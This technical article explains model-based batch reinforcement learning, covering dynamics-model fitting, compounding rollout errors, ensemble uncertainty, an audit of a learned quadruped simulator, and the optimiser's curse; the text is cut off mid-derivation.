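# Model-based batch reinforcement learning: training a policy from recorded trajectories without overfitting it to the learned dynamics model

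## Learning a control policy from recorded system data

Model-based batch reinforcement learning designs a controller from recordings of a system's past behaviour. An engineer first fits a dynamics model, a function that predicts the system's next state from its current state and the action applied to it. An optimisation algorithm then searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises reward in that model. The policy is not run on the system itself until training has finished. "Batch" refers to the fixed set of recordings. Many recent papers use "offline" instead, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) treats the two words as synonyms.

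The method suits machinery that already has a working controller and is too expensive to experiment on. *Ensembles for Continuous Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (Duell and Udluft, 2013) gives the example of a gas turbine, whose operator wants a given power output with low emissions and little combustion humming (pressure oscillations in the burner). In the paper's simulation, which resembles this problem, the controller adjusts two settings, pilot and boost. Raising pilot reduces humming but increases emissions. Raising boost also reduces humming but builds up thermal stress, so the harm from overusing it appears late. On a real turbine, a bad policy can cause lost load or damaged hardware, so learning has to start from data recorded during regular operation.

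### Terms and notation

Reinforcement learning describes such a problem as a Markov decision process, a system that moves in discrete time steps and whose next state depends only on the current state and action.

| Term | Notation | Meaning | In the turbine |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | $s_t$ | Everything at step $t$ that bears on what happens next | Load, humming, emissions, temperature, current pilot and boost |
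| Action | $a_t$ | The controller's input at step $t$ | A change in pilot and a change in boost |
| Reward | $r_t = r(s_t,a_t)$ | The score for one step | A weighted sum of humming, emissions and thermal stress, counted as costs |
| Dynamics | $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ | The probability of each next state | The behaviour of the combustion process |
| Policy | $\pi(a\mid s)$ | The probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$ | The new controller |
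| Trajectory | $\tau=(s_0,a_0,r_0,s_1,a_1,r_1,\dots)$ | A time-ordered record of states, actions and rewards | One continuous stretch of the log |
| Behaviour policy | $\pi_\beta$ | Whatever chose the actions in the log | The existing controller, or its operators |
| Batch | $\mathcal D=\{(s,a,r,s')\}$ | All recorded transitions, with $s'$ the state that followed | The whole log |

The state is often harder to obtain than the table suggests. In the turbine simulation, measured emissions blend values from several past time steps, so the readings at one time step do not determine the readings at the next. A common remedy is to use a window of recent readings as the state.

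A policy's quality is its expected discounted return,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the average runs over the randomness in both the policy and the system. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Hein, Udluft and colleagues (2017), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark*, planned 50 steps ahead and chose $\gamma\approx 0.972$ so that the last of those rewards carried a quarter of the weight of the first. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$, here about 36 steps, indicates how far ahead rewards still matter. A related quantity, the Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on.

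Coverage is how much of the space of states and actions the log contains. What matters most is whether it contains the parts that a good policy would visit. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, express this as a ratio. Let $d^{\mathrm b}(s,a)$ be the share of the log that falls on a state-action pair, and $d^\star(s,a)$ the share of time, discounted like the rewards, that the best possible policy would spend there. Then

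$$C^\star=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\star(s,a)}{d^{\mathrm b}(s,a)}.$$

If the existing controller already acts like the best one, $C^\star$ is close to 1. If the best policy would spend a tenth of its time in a condition that makes up a thousandth of the log, $C^\star$ is at least 100, and if the log lacks that condition, $C^\star$ is infinite. An engineer usually cannot compute $C^\star$, because the best policy is unknown, but it shows why the size of a log is a poor measure of how useful it is. Years of data from a controller that hardly varies its settings may contain almost no information about the settings that would have worked better.

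### Fitting a model and optimising inside it

The first stage is ordinary supervised learning. Each recorded transition provides an input $(s,a)$ and a target $s'$, and a regression method, usually a neural network, fits a model $\hat P$ to these pairs. Sometimes the model must also predict the reward. In the industrial tasks that Hein and colleagues considered, the reward formula was always known, so the model only had to predict the quantities used in it.

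In the second stage, the model replaces the real system. Each rollout starts from a state, often one from the log. The policy selects an action, the model predicts the next state, and that prediction becomes the input for the next step. After a set number of steps, the algorithm adds up the discounted rewards and adjusts the policy to increase the total. The algorithm can repeat this process millions of times without risk to the turbine.

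Model-free batch methods skip the model and learn the Q-function directly from the log. They rely on a recursion that the best policy's Q-function satisfies:

$$Q^\star(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q^\star(s',a')\big].$$

For each recorded transition, the algorithm adds the logged reward to the discounted value that its current Q-function assigns to the best action in the next state, then moves its estimate for $(s,a)$ towards the sum. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. The policy then picks the action with the highest estimated value. Such methods need less memory and simulate no trajectories in which prediction errors could build up.

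A dynamics model has other advantages. Every transition shows how the system responds, including those recorded while the controller was performing badly. If the operator later decides that emissions matter more than humming, the same model can be used with the new reward. Rollouts can also follow long sequences of actions that no operator ever applied, so the learned policy may outperform the one that produced the data. Chen and colleagues show that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, model-based algorithms can learn from as little data as any method could, up to logarithmic factors, whereas many classical model-free algorithms, including standard Q-learning, need more in some regimes. These results do not automatically extend to neural networks and continuous states.

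Hein and colleagues compared model-free and model-based methods on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator that stands in for the real system and reproduces common difficulties of industrial plant, such as delayed effects, noise and hidden variables. All methods used the same 100,000 recorded transitions. The model-free method, neural fitted Q-iteration, came last. A policy network trained through the dynamics model did better, and a method that used the model to search for a good action sequence at every step did best. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the model-free method, which could choose among only 27 discrete actions while the others adjusted the settings continuously. The model-free method also relied on the dynamics model for selecting a policy. Its policies got better and worse from one iteration to the next with no sign of when to stop, so Hein and colleagues kept the one that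 scored highest in the model.

A drawback of the model-based approach is that the model's errors persist throughout training. When a learner can still interact with the system, wrong predictions tend to get corrected, because the policy acts on them, performs worse than predicted, and produces new data for the next fit. He (2023), in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this correction is unavailable in the batch setting. Model-free methods have a similar problem, since the log has no data to correct an inflated value for an action that nobody took. Duell and Udluft trained a model-free method 25 times on their turbine simulation, for 2,500 passes each, and tested the policy after every pass. Performance never settled, and training for longer did not reduce the chance of ending with a poor policy.

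### Model return and real return

A policy trained in a model has two scores. Its real return $J(\pi)$ is the total it earns on the real system, with dynamics $P$. Its model return $\hat J(\pi)$ is the same sum with $\hat P$ in place of $P$. The difference between them,

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi),$$

is the amount by which the model flatters the policy. During training the optimiser has access only to $\hat J$. It looks for policies with a high model return, and some of those owe their score to the model's mistakes, a failure known as model exploitation.

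A policy that has gained its score this way is overfitted to the model. This differs from the more familiar problem of a model overfitted to its data, which has learned peculiarities of its training recordings and predicts them much better than new ones. Engineers detect that problem by keeping some trajectories out of the fit and measuring the prediction error on them. But the held-out trajectories also come from the behaviour policy, so a small error on them means that the model predicts well where the old controller operated, and the new policy may operate elsewhere.

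Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system that has one state and two actions. The first action gives an average reward of 1 and the second an average of 0, each with random noise of variance 1. The log has $N$ entries, all but one of which record the first action. The model is the average recorded reward of each action, and the policy picks the action with the higher average. With $N=1000$, the model's mean squared error is about 0.002, excluding unpredictable noise and weighting the actions as the log does. The model would therefore pass any held-out test on similar data. But its estimate for the second action rests on a single noisy record, which has about a 16% chance of exceeding the first action's average. If it does, the policy picks the second action, with a model return of roughly 1 or more and a real return of 0.

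Recording more data from the existing controller, a standard remedy for an overfitted model, does not help here because the one estimate that decides the outcome never improves. The average error shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, but the chance of the wrong choice stays near 16%, and Chen and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.075 for every $N\ge 2$. The error in this example is in the estimated reward, but a dynamics model can be wrong in the same way wherever the log contains little data.

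How much this matters in practice depends on the data. Hein and colleagues took policies from ten training runs, including half-trained ones, and plotted the average reward the model predicted for the next 50 steps against the average reward measured on the benchmark. Policies that scored higher in the model were likely to score higher on the benchmark, and they recommend using the model to select policies. In the same experiments, policies with similar training errors performed considerably differently on the benchmark. The model was therefore useful for separating bad policies from decent ones, but probably much less useful for choosing among the best. This was also a favourable case, since the training data came from random actions, which cover a far wider range of situations than a plant's normal log. Hein and colleagues note that real historical data might come from a constant default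 controller.

### Origins of the method

The idea of learning a model and planning with it goes back at least to Richard Sutton's 1991 Dyna architecture. The abstract of *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes the learned world models as "ofttimes incorrect", but Dyna kept acting in the world and updating its model as it learned.

The batch version came from industrial control. *Method for the Computer-Assisted Control and/or Regulation of a Technical System* (European Patent Office, 2012), a patent with a priority date of January 2007, describes both stages. First, a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal memory from step to step, learns the system's dynamics from historical data. A second network, coupled to the first, then learns to control the system. The patent lists gas turbines as an application. The policy network in the comparison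 by Hein and colleagues belongs to this family, known as recurrent control neural networks. Its actions feed into the dynamics model, and the training signal passes back through the model to the policy's weights.

In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) dealt directly with the learned model's errors. They used "model bias" to mean the built-in assumption that a learned model resembles the real environment closely enough. A small set of observations is compatible with many dynamics functions, and an algorithm that commits to one of them will make essentially arbitrary predictions away from the data, with full confidence. PILCO instead uses a Gaussian process, which represents a distribution over possible functions and is less certain farther from the observations. The algorithm carries that uncertainty through every step of its long-term predictions. On a physical cart with a swinging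 pole, it learned to swing the pole up and balance it from 17.5 seconds of experience. PILCO is not a batch method, because after each round of optimisation it runs the new policy on the system, records the result and refits the model.

The fixed-data problem got its name in work from 2005 onwards, and a 2012 survey by Lange and colleagues became a standard reference for it. Levine and colleagues note that early methods mostly relied on small datasets for small problems. Deep neural networks made large logs usable, and in 2020 several groups combined these networks with the two-stage method. A survey by He describes three of the resulting algorithms. MOReL fits several dynamics models and ends a rollout with a penalty when the rollout reaches a state and action on which the models disagree too much. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward at each step. BREMEN starts from an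 imitation of the behaviour policy and then improves it repeatedly, limiting how much the policy can change each time.

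## Preparing the recordings and fitting the dynamics model

All of these algorithms start from a dynamics model fitted to a log, and the log usually needs preparation first. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice because the training loss still falls when the data is badly prepared. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, documents several such mistakes in a published model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. The model first appeared in *Robotic World Model* (2025), and Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) adapted it in *Offline Robotic World Model* to train policies from recorded data alone. They released their code, one data file and one trained copy of the model, and Singh, an independent researcher, audited all three. The audit covers one robot with one trotting gait on flat ground. The recording comes from a physics simulator, nothing in the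 audit ran on hardware, and no other group has reproduced the results.

### From log to training examples

Preparing the recordings starts with finding where each trajectory begins and ends. The ANYmal file has 10,000 rows, one for every 20 milliseconds, and contains ten 20-second episodes, but its end-of-episode column is all zeros. Singh located the episodes by finding ten resets, rows in which every joint speed and joint command is exactly zero. The released code ignored these resets. It cut the file into 9,961 training windows of 40 rows, and 352 of them joined the end of one episode to the start of the next, so that a trotting robot appeared to jump to its starting pose. In 32 comparisons, the faulty windows never measurably hurt the model, and in nine they helped. But windows that cross a boundary can also carry rows from a test episode into the training data.

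The next step is to match each action with the state it caused. A row that lists a state and an action may record the action taken in that state or the action that led to it. In the ANYmal file, each row holds the command that produced the state beside it. The twelve exact zeros at resets also show this, since a policy network would almost never output them. The released training code pairs commands and states correctly, but the evaluation code used the command from one row earlier, a kind of error that does not show up in summary plots. Singh found that this mismatch raised the measured error by 55% one step ahead and by 37% at 32 steps. From 100 steps on, the effect was too uncertain to judge.

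Like the turbine model, the robot model needs a window of recent readings. The ANYmal model takes the last 32 states and commands, which cover 0.64 seconds. Checking only one-step predictions may not reveal that a model lacks the history it needs. *RTS Smoother-Guided Learning of Physics-Based Neural Differential Models* (2026) explains that an error in an unmeasured variable can have little effect after one step and appear only several steps later, once it has spread to the measured variables.

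The variables also need comparable scales. A common method, used for example in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is to subtract the mean of each state, action and change of state and divide by its standard deviation. The choice of scale determines which errors count most in the loss. In one experiment, Singh replaced the original code's fixed scales with each variable's spread in the data, and later found that this gave body tilt and vertical speed far too little weight. Angles need separate treatment because 359° and 1° are only 2° apart but differ numerically by 358. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) replaced each joint angle of a simulated robot arm with its sine and cosine, which made predictions notably more accurate over the first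 50 steps.

It is worth checking which situations the log contains before fitting a model. In the 10,000 rows of the ANYmal log, the robot never falls, and a thigh touches the ground in only one row. The log has 21 stretches of walking, each at a constant velocity command. Policy training used a much wider range of commands, and Singh calculated that only 12.8% of them were near a recorded one. For a plant, the equivalent check is to list the conditions the new controller must handle, including faults, and count the rows near each.

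### Splitting by whole trajectory

Neighbouring rows of a log are nearly identical, so randomly splitting rows or windows puts near-copies of the test data into the training set. For example, two 400-row windows that start one row apart share 399 rows. The usual precaution is to hold out whole trajectories.

Overlapping windows also make a test seem to provide more evidence than it does. A 1,000-row episode contains 601 windows of 400 rows, but only two fit without overlapping. Two held-out episodes therefore give four independent tests of a long rollout. Singh at first counted 3,200 overlapping windows from such a pair as separate evidence. The worst 5% of them accounted for 92.6% of the total error, and that share came entirely from two short stretches of data that had been sampled repeatedly.

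Four tests are too few to show reliably which of two models is better, because one of two equally good models would win all four by chance one time in eight. In an earlier paper on the same model, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), Singh got more test data from the ten episodes by training five sets of models, each with a different pair of episodes held out. Every episode then serves as test data once, which gives 20 independent trajectories. Confidence intervals should be computed by resampling whole trajectories. Even so, a held-out ANYmal episode only tests the model on other velocity commands in the same gait.

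### The usual model and its loss

At 50 rows per second the robot's state hardly changes from one row to the next, and a network that merely copied its input would already look accurate. Most models therefore predict the change. *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023) writes out the standard form, a Gaussian distribution centred on the current state plus a predicted change:

$$\hat P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=\mathcal N\big(s_t+\mu_\theta(s_t,a_t),\ \Sigma_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

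A neural network with weights $\theta$ outputs both the mean change $\mu_\theta$ and the variances $\Sigma_\theta$, one for each state variable. Training maximises the probability that the model assigns to the recorded transitions. For a single variable whose recorded change is $\Delta$, this amounts to minimising

$$\ell=\frac{(\Delta-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}+\log\sigma^2$$

averaged over the data. A larger variance $\sigma^2$ makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The two balance when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error for similar inputs, so a well-fitted network reports high variance where the system is noisy. With the variance held fixed, the loss reduces to ordinary squared error.

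The predicted variance describes randomness in the system, or aleatoric uncertainty. It does not show where the log lacks data. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, point out that for inputs unlike the training data it can take any value at all. Their remedy is an ensemble. They train several networks, five in their experiments, each on its own random resample of the transitions, drawn with replacement. Where data are plentiful, the networks learn similar functions. Elsewhere little forces them to agree, so the spread of their predictions,

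$$u(s,a)=\operatorname{std}_{b}\big[\mu_{b}(s,a)\big],\qquad b=1,\dots,B,$$

serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would remove. Li and colleagues use a cheaper version, with five output layers on top of one shared recurrent network, and subtract the disagreement from the reward during policy training.

No variant of this model is best everywhere. When Lambert and colleagues compared networks that predict the change with networks that predict the next state directly, and single networks with ensembles, the ranking differed across three simulated robots. On a simple linear system, a linear model did about as well as the neural networks, so it is worth fitting one too. It is also worth comparing every model with a forecast that repeats the last state, because a model that is less accurate than that forecast at some horizon has no predictive skill there.

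### How errors grow along a rollout

A short argument shows how fast prediction errors can build up along a rollout. Suppose the model's one-step error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, and that two input states a distance $e$ apart lead to predictions at most $Le$ apart. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the rollout and the real trajectory after $k$ steps under the same actions. At the next step, the wrong input contributes at most $Le_k$ and the model's own error at most $\varepsilon$:

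$$e_{k+1}\le L\,e_k+\varepsilon,\qquad e_0=0.$$

Applying this $H$ times gives, for $L\neq 1$,

$$e_H\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}.$$

With an error of 0.01 per step and an amplification of $L=1.1$, the bound after 50 steps is $0.01\cdot(1.1^{50}-1)/0.1\approx 11.6$. If errors are measured in standard deviations of the state, the model's prediction may be more than eleven standard deviations off by then. The bound is 0.5 with $L=1$ and just under 0.1 with $L=0.9$. Lowering $L$ from 1.1 to 0.9 therefore shrinks the bound by a factor of more than 100, whereas halving the one-step error only halves it.

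*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) proves the bound in this form. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the same formula with $L$ describing the real system instead of the model. In the first version, $\varepsilon$ must bound the model's error along the real trajectory, while in the second it must do so at the states the rollout visits, which may be far from any data. Both versions need a worst-case error, but a held-out test normally measures an average.

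Actual errors often stay well below the bound. When Lambert and colleagues simulated linear systems of varying stability, the error quickly settled at a steady level for stable systems but diverged too fast to plot for unstable ones. Errors on many simulated robots also levelled off, but usually after the predictions had become useless for control.

These errors carry over into the predicted return. In *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021) show that even for the policy that produced the data, the gap between the return the model predicts and the real return can grow with the square of the horizon, until discounting limits it.

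### Training on one step or on several

How strongly a model amplifies its own errors depends partly on how it was trained. In one-step training, the network receives recorded states and actions and predicts only the next state. Teacher forcing covers a stretch of several steps, but supplies the true recorded state before each prediction. In both cases the network never encounters its own mistakes. Multi-step training, also called rollout training, feeds the predictions back in for $N$ steps and adds up the errors along the way:

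$$\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\alpha^k\,d(\hat s_{t+k},s_{t+k}),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the predicted and recorded states and $\alpha$ can give later steps less weight. Li and colleagues use $N=8$. Their paper includes the factor $\alpha$, but Singh found that the released code does not.

One-step training is sometimes better than multi-step training. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on linear systems, for which exact answers are possible. When the model receives the full state, a one-step model has the lowest error once there is enough data, even over long horizons. But if the model receives only part of the state and treats it as complete, a predictor with a separate output for each future step can be much less biased. Logs from real machinery often record only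 part of the state.

Singh compared the training methods on the 20 held-out ANYmal trajectories. The numbers below are ratios of prediction errors, so a value above 1 means multi-step training was better. At 50 steps per second, 100 steps last two seconds, which is also how long Li and colleagues run the model during policy training.

| Comparison | 1 step | 24 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
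| Teacher forcing / multi-step training | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| One-step training / 8-step training | 0.86 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 5.4 |

Models trained to predict one step ahead (teacher forcing) were more accurate at one step than models trained over multiple steps, but their error at 100 steps was 2.6 times as large. From step 29 on, the teacher-forced model was less accurate than assuming that the state stays the same. The long-horizon result is solid for this dataset, since multi-step training beat teacher forcing at 368 steps on all ten episodes. The advantage of teacher forcing at one step is less certain, as it appeared on only six of the ten. Even the multi-step model was not good. Its position error over two seconds was 0.51 metres, which was better than the teacher-forced model's 0.84 but worse than the 0.45 from assuming that the robot keeps its last measured velocity.

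To explain the reversal, Singh started pairs of rollouts from almost identical internal states and measured how fast they drifted apart. In models trained to predict one step ahead, the gap grew at 0.61 per second, which multiplies a small error by about 3.4 over 100 steps. In models trained on rollouts of eight of their own predicted steps, the gap shrank at 0.43 per second, to less than half over the same 100 steps. Models trained over longer horizons damped errors more strongly. The released model does not fit this pattern, because it amplifies small errors at 0.70 per second and still predicts well. This may be because it had about 750 times as much training data, which may have included the test trajectories.

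Choosing a model by its one-step error can therefore pick the wrong one. Among 57 models that Singh trained in different ways, those with lower one-step error tended to have higher error at 100 steps. Networks are often made smaller by setting their smallest weights to zero. Doing this to the smallest 30% of a model's weights preserved 90% of its advantage over the hold-last-state forecast at one step, but only 39% at 100 steps. Error at eight steps predicted error at 100 steps much better than one-step error did.

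### How far to trust ensemble disagreement

Li and colleagues report that the disagreement between their five output layers closely follows the trend of the prediction error. Singh tested this on the released model and confirmed it for the ordering of errors, with a rank correlation of +0.90 at 100 steps (+1 would mean identical order). Part of this correlation arises because error and disagreement both tend to grow along a rollout. But disagreement also ranked errors better than step count did at every horizon from eight steps on.

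The disagreement greatly understates the size of the prediction error. If it were a calibrated standard deviation, 68% of outcomes would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction, but at 100 steps only 4.6% did. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 at one step, by 31 at 100 steps and by 42 at 368 steps.

Singh traced the shortfall at long horizons mainly to how the released code runs a rollout. After every step, it averages the five predictions and feeds the average back to all five output layers, so their differences can't build up. Letting each output layer continue from its own prediction raised coverage at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%. The shared network is another cause, because the output layers can disagree only about what it passes to them. Five separately trained models were twice as well calibrated, though still much too confident. The disagreement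 was too small even at one step, before differences could build up.

A separate fault affects the variance that each output layer predicts for itself. The released code does not use the likelihood loss given above. It draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and squares that sample's error. For a recorded value $y$, the expected result is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\mu+\sigma\xi-y)^2\big]=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,1),$$

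which is smallest at $\sigma=0$ however noisy the system is. Li and colleagues took the small variances as a sign that the robot's motion has little randomness, but the loss would have produced them anyway. The policy never uses these variances, so the fault does not affect it directly. It also seems to be rare: of 13 public code bases descended from the work of Chua and colleagues, only one other or this one, a single code base in all, can train the variance in this way.

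Rescaling the uncertainty estimate can correct part of the shortfall. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses temperature scaling, which fits a correction factor on validation data. One factor would not be enough for the ANYmal model, because the shortfall grows along the rollout. Singh fitted a separate factor for each horizon on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. Coverage at one standard deviation came within ten percentage points of its target at all six horizons. Large errors were still more common than the corrected estimate implied. At 100 steps, 84% of outcomes fell within two standard deviations instead of 95%. Similarly, the weight $\lambda$ of a reward penalty can compensate for disagreement that is too small by a constant factor, but not by a factor that grows from 6.6 to 31 within a rollout.

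### Accurate models and failing policies

A model can also predict well and still be bad for control. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) called this problem objective mismatch in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, because training maximizes the likelihood the model assigns to the data, while the user wants a controller that earns reward. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, and compared each model's likelihood with the reward of a controller that planned with it. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on data from expert trajectories, but there was no clear trend on data spread across the whole state space.

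They then altered the last layer of one cart-pole model, searching for weights that lowered the reward without hurting the likelihood. Reward dropped from 176 to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly. This proves that such models exist, but they searched for one deliberately, so ordinary training may not produce them. A survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found 46 papers proposing remedies. The most common approach is to train the model to give correct value estimates, even if it predicts some details of the next state badly.

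The ANYmal audit found a similar split, though it did not search for bad models. Singh built a simulation in MuJoCo, a standard physics engine, to stand in for the real robot. To check the simulation, Singh ran the walking policy released by Li and colleagues in it, and the policy worked, falling in one of 80 episodes. Singh then trained new policies inside different dynamics models and ran them in the MuJoCo simulation.

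Policies trained in the released model could walk but often fell. Policies trained in three models that Singh fitted to the ten recorded episodes fell every time, even though their returns in those models were higher (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, against 2.07 for the policy from the released model). The recording contains no falls, and the fitted models had not learned to predict them, with at most 0.2% of their rollouts ending in a fall. The failed policies' states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the released walking policy.

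More data did not solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million transitions in MuJoCo, including random motion and the behaviour of poor policies. One model trained on them predicted held-out MuJoCo data better than the released model did at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But 39% of the released walking policy's rollouts in this new model ended in a fall, compared with none in the released model. A policy trained in a less fully trained version learned to end each rollout immediately, because the penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward for walking. These failures were partly due to the scaling mistake described earlier and to training the models on only a fraction of the data.

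The final experiment avoided both flaws by fine-tuning the released model on MuJoCo data in small amounts. Singh tested 18 fine-tuned copies, training two or three policies in each. Each policy received a walking score from 0 to 1 for following velocity commands without falling. The released walking policy scores 0.942, and standing still scores 0.069. A copy failed if at least two of its policies scored below 0.15.

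| Learning rate | Fine-tuning steps | Copies tested | Copies that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Original | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Original | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| One tenth | 80 | 2 | 0 |
| One tenth | 160 | 2 | 2 |
| One tenth | 320 | 2 | 2 |

All 18 copies predicted the test physics better than the released model at one and eight steps, but 13 of them failed. The three copies with the lowest one-step error all failed, as did the three with the lowest eight-step error. Longer checks were less misleading, since only two copies improved on the released model at 100 steps. It is unclear whether 100-step error can rank the copies by how well their policies walk, because the estimated rank correlation was +0.16, with an interval from −0.34 to +0.65.

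Singh does not know why better short-range prediction came with worse policies. One untested explanation is that fine-tuning made the output layers disagree more, so the penalty made walking harder to learn. The evidence is also narrow, because all 18 copies were made from one model, the search deliberately concentrated on the point where policies stop walking, and the policies had only 500 training updates, the most that a 2017 laptop allowed. The results do show that a model can improve on a standard prediction test and become useless for training a policy.

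Of the checks, running the released walking policy inside each model ranked the models most accurately. Two measurements from these runs, how well the policy followed its commands and how much the output layers disagreed, had rank correlations of about +0.8 with the walking scores. This was a secondary result, and the test may only detect how far a copy has moved from the original. It also requires a policy that already works, such as a plant's existing automatic controller. An engineer can run that controller inside the dynamics model and compare the rollouts with the log before training a new policy.

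## Why a policy trained in the model learns the model's errors

A dynamics model is usually least accurate where the log has few records. An optimiser ranks policies only by their return in the model, so it tends to select policies whose return the model overestimates. Those policies then take the system into conditions that the old controller seldom reached, where the model's errors are larger and further optimisation can exploit them to raise the model return even more.

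### A plant with one valve

Suppose a plant has one valve, with a setting $a$ between 0 and 10. The plant's next output, which is also its reward, is $10a-a^2$, so the best setting is 5, which yields 25. An engineer does not know this formula and has only a log from a controller that used the settings 1, 2 and 3 and got outputs of 9, 16 and 21.

The engineer fits a straight line by least squares. The average setting is 2 and the average output is 15.33. The slope is

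$$\frac{(1-2)\cdot 9+(2-2)\cdot 16+(3-2)\cdot 21}{(1-2)^2+(2-2)^2+(3-2)^2}=\frac{12}{2}=6,$$

and the intercept is $15.33-6\cdot 2=3.33$, so the model is $3.33+6a$. On the log it errs by at most 0.67. It would also pass a test on a new record from the same range: at a setting of 2.5 it predicts 18.33, and the plant produces 18.75.

The line rises everywhere, so the optimiser picks $a=10$. The model predicts an output of 63.3 there, but the plant produces 0, which is worse than anything in the log.

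| Setting | Model | Plant | Model minus plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in the log) | 9.3 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 2 (in the log) | 15.3 | 16 | −0.7 |
| 3 (in the log) | 21.3 | 21 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 25 | 8.3 |
| 7 | 45.3 | 21 | 24.3 |
| 10 | 63.3 | 0 | 63.3 |

The model's error at any setting is

$$(3.33+6a)-(10a-a^2)=(a-2)^2-0.67,$$

so it grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the log. An optimiser that starts at 3 and raises the setting gradually does improve the plant at first. Beyond 5 the plant gets worse, and beyond 7 it does worse than it did at 3. The model return keeps rising by 6 per unit throughout, so it contains no hint of where to stop. Between 3 and 10 the model return goes up by 42. The plant's output falls by 21 over the same range, and the growing error supplies the other 63.

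Ten thousand more records at the same three settings would produce the same line. The engineer would find little reason in the log to prefer a quadratic model, though it would recover the plant's formula exactly and lead the optimiser to 5. If the plant's sensor is noisy, errors of 0.67 look like measurement noise.

### The optimiser's curse

Far from the log, the valve model's errors are all upward. But choosing the option with the highest score inflates that score even when errors are as likely to be negative as positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

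Let option $i$ have the true value $\mu_i$ and the estimate $V_i$, and suppose that each estimate is right on average. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}\ \ge\ V_{i^*}-\mu_j\ \ge\ V_j-\mu_j .$$

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than $j$, and the right one because no estimate is higher than $V_{i^*}$. The last quantity has mean zero, so the chosen option's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof.

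The size of the effect is easy to calculate when $N$ policies are equally good and each score contains an independent, standard normal error. The best score then exceeds the truth by an average of

$$N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. This is a special case of the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). The excess is 0.56 for two policies, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, in units of the error's standard deviation. It grows slowly and never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is about 5.3 for a million policies.

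The errors of policies scored in one dynamics model are correlated, because similar policies visit similar states and share the errors there. An error common to every candidate cancels out of the comparison. Smith and Winkler note that this kind of positive correlation makes the effect smaller. Real differences between the options also make it smaller. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected excess is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the excess falls to 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which replaced the original figures because a simulation error had made them too small.

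If all the policies are equally good, an inflated score leads to disappointment but not to a worse choice. The choice gets worse when some scores are much less reliable than others. Suppose every score is right on average. Ten policies stay within well-recorded conditions, and each has a real return of 1 and a scoring error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ten others leave those conditions, and each has a real return of 0 and a scoring error with a standard deviation of 1. The best score averages 1.15 among the reliable policies and 1.54 among the unreliable ones, and a policy with a real return of 0 gets the highest score about three times in four.

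### The telescoping lemma

In a task with many steps, model errors can raise a policy's score at every state it reaches. An exact formula relates these errors to the gap between the policy's return in the model and its real return. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this formula the telescoping lemma in *MOPO*, and it is closely related to the older simulation lemma.

Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the value of state $s$, the return to expect on the real system from following $\pi$ from there. For each state and action, define

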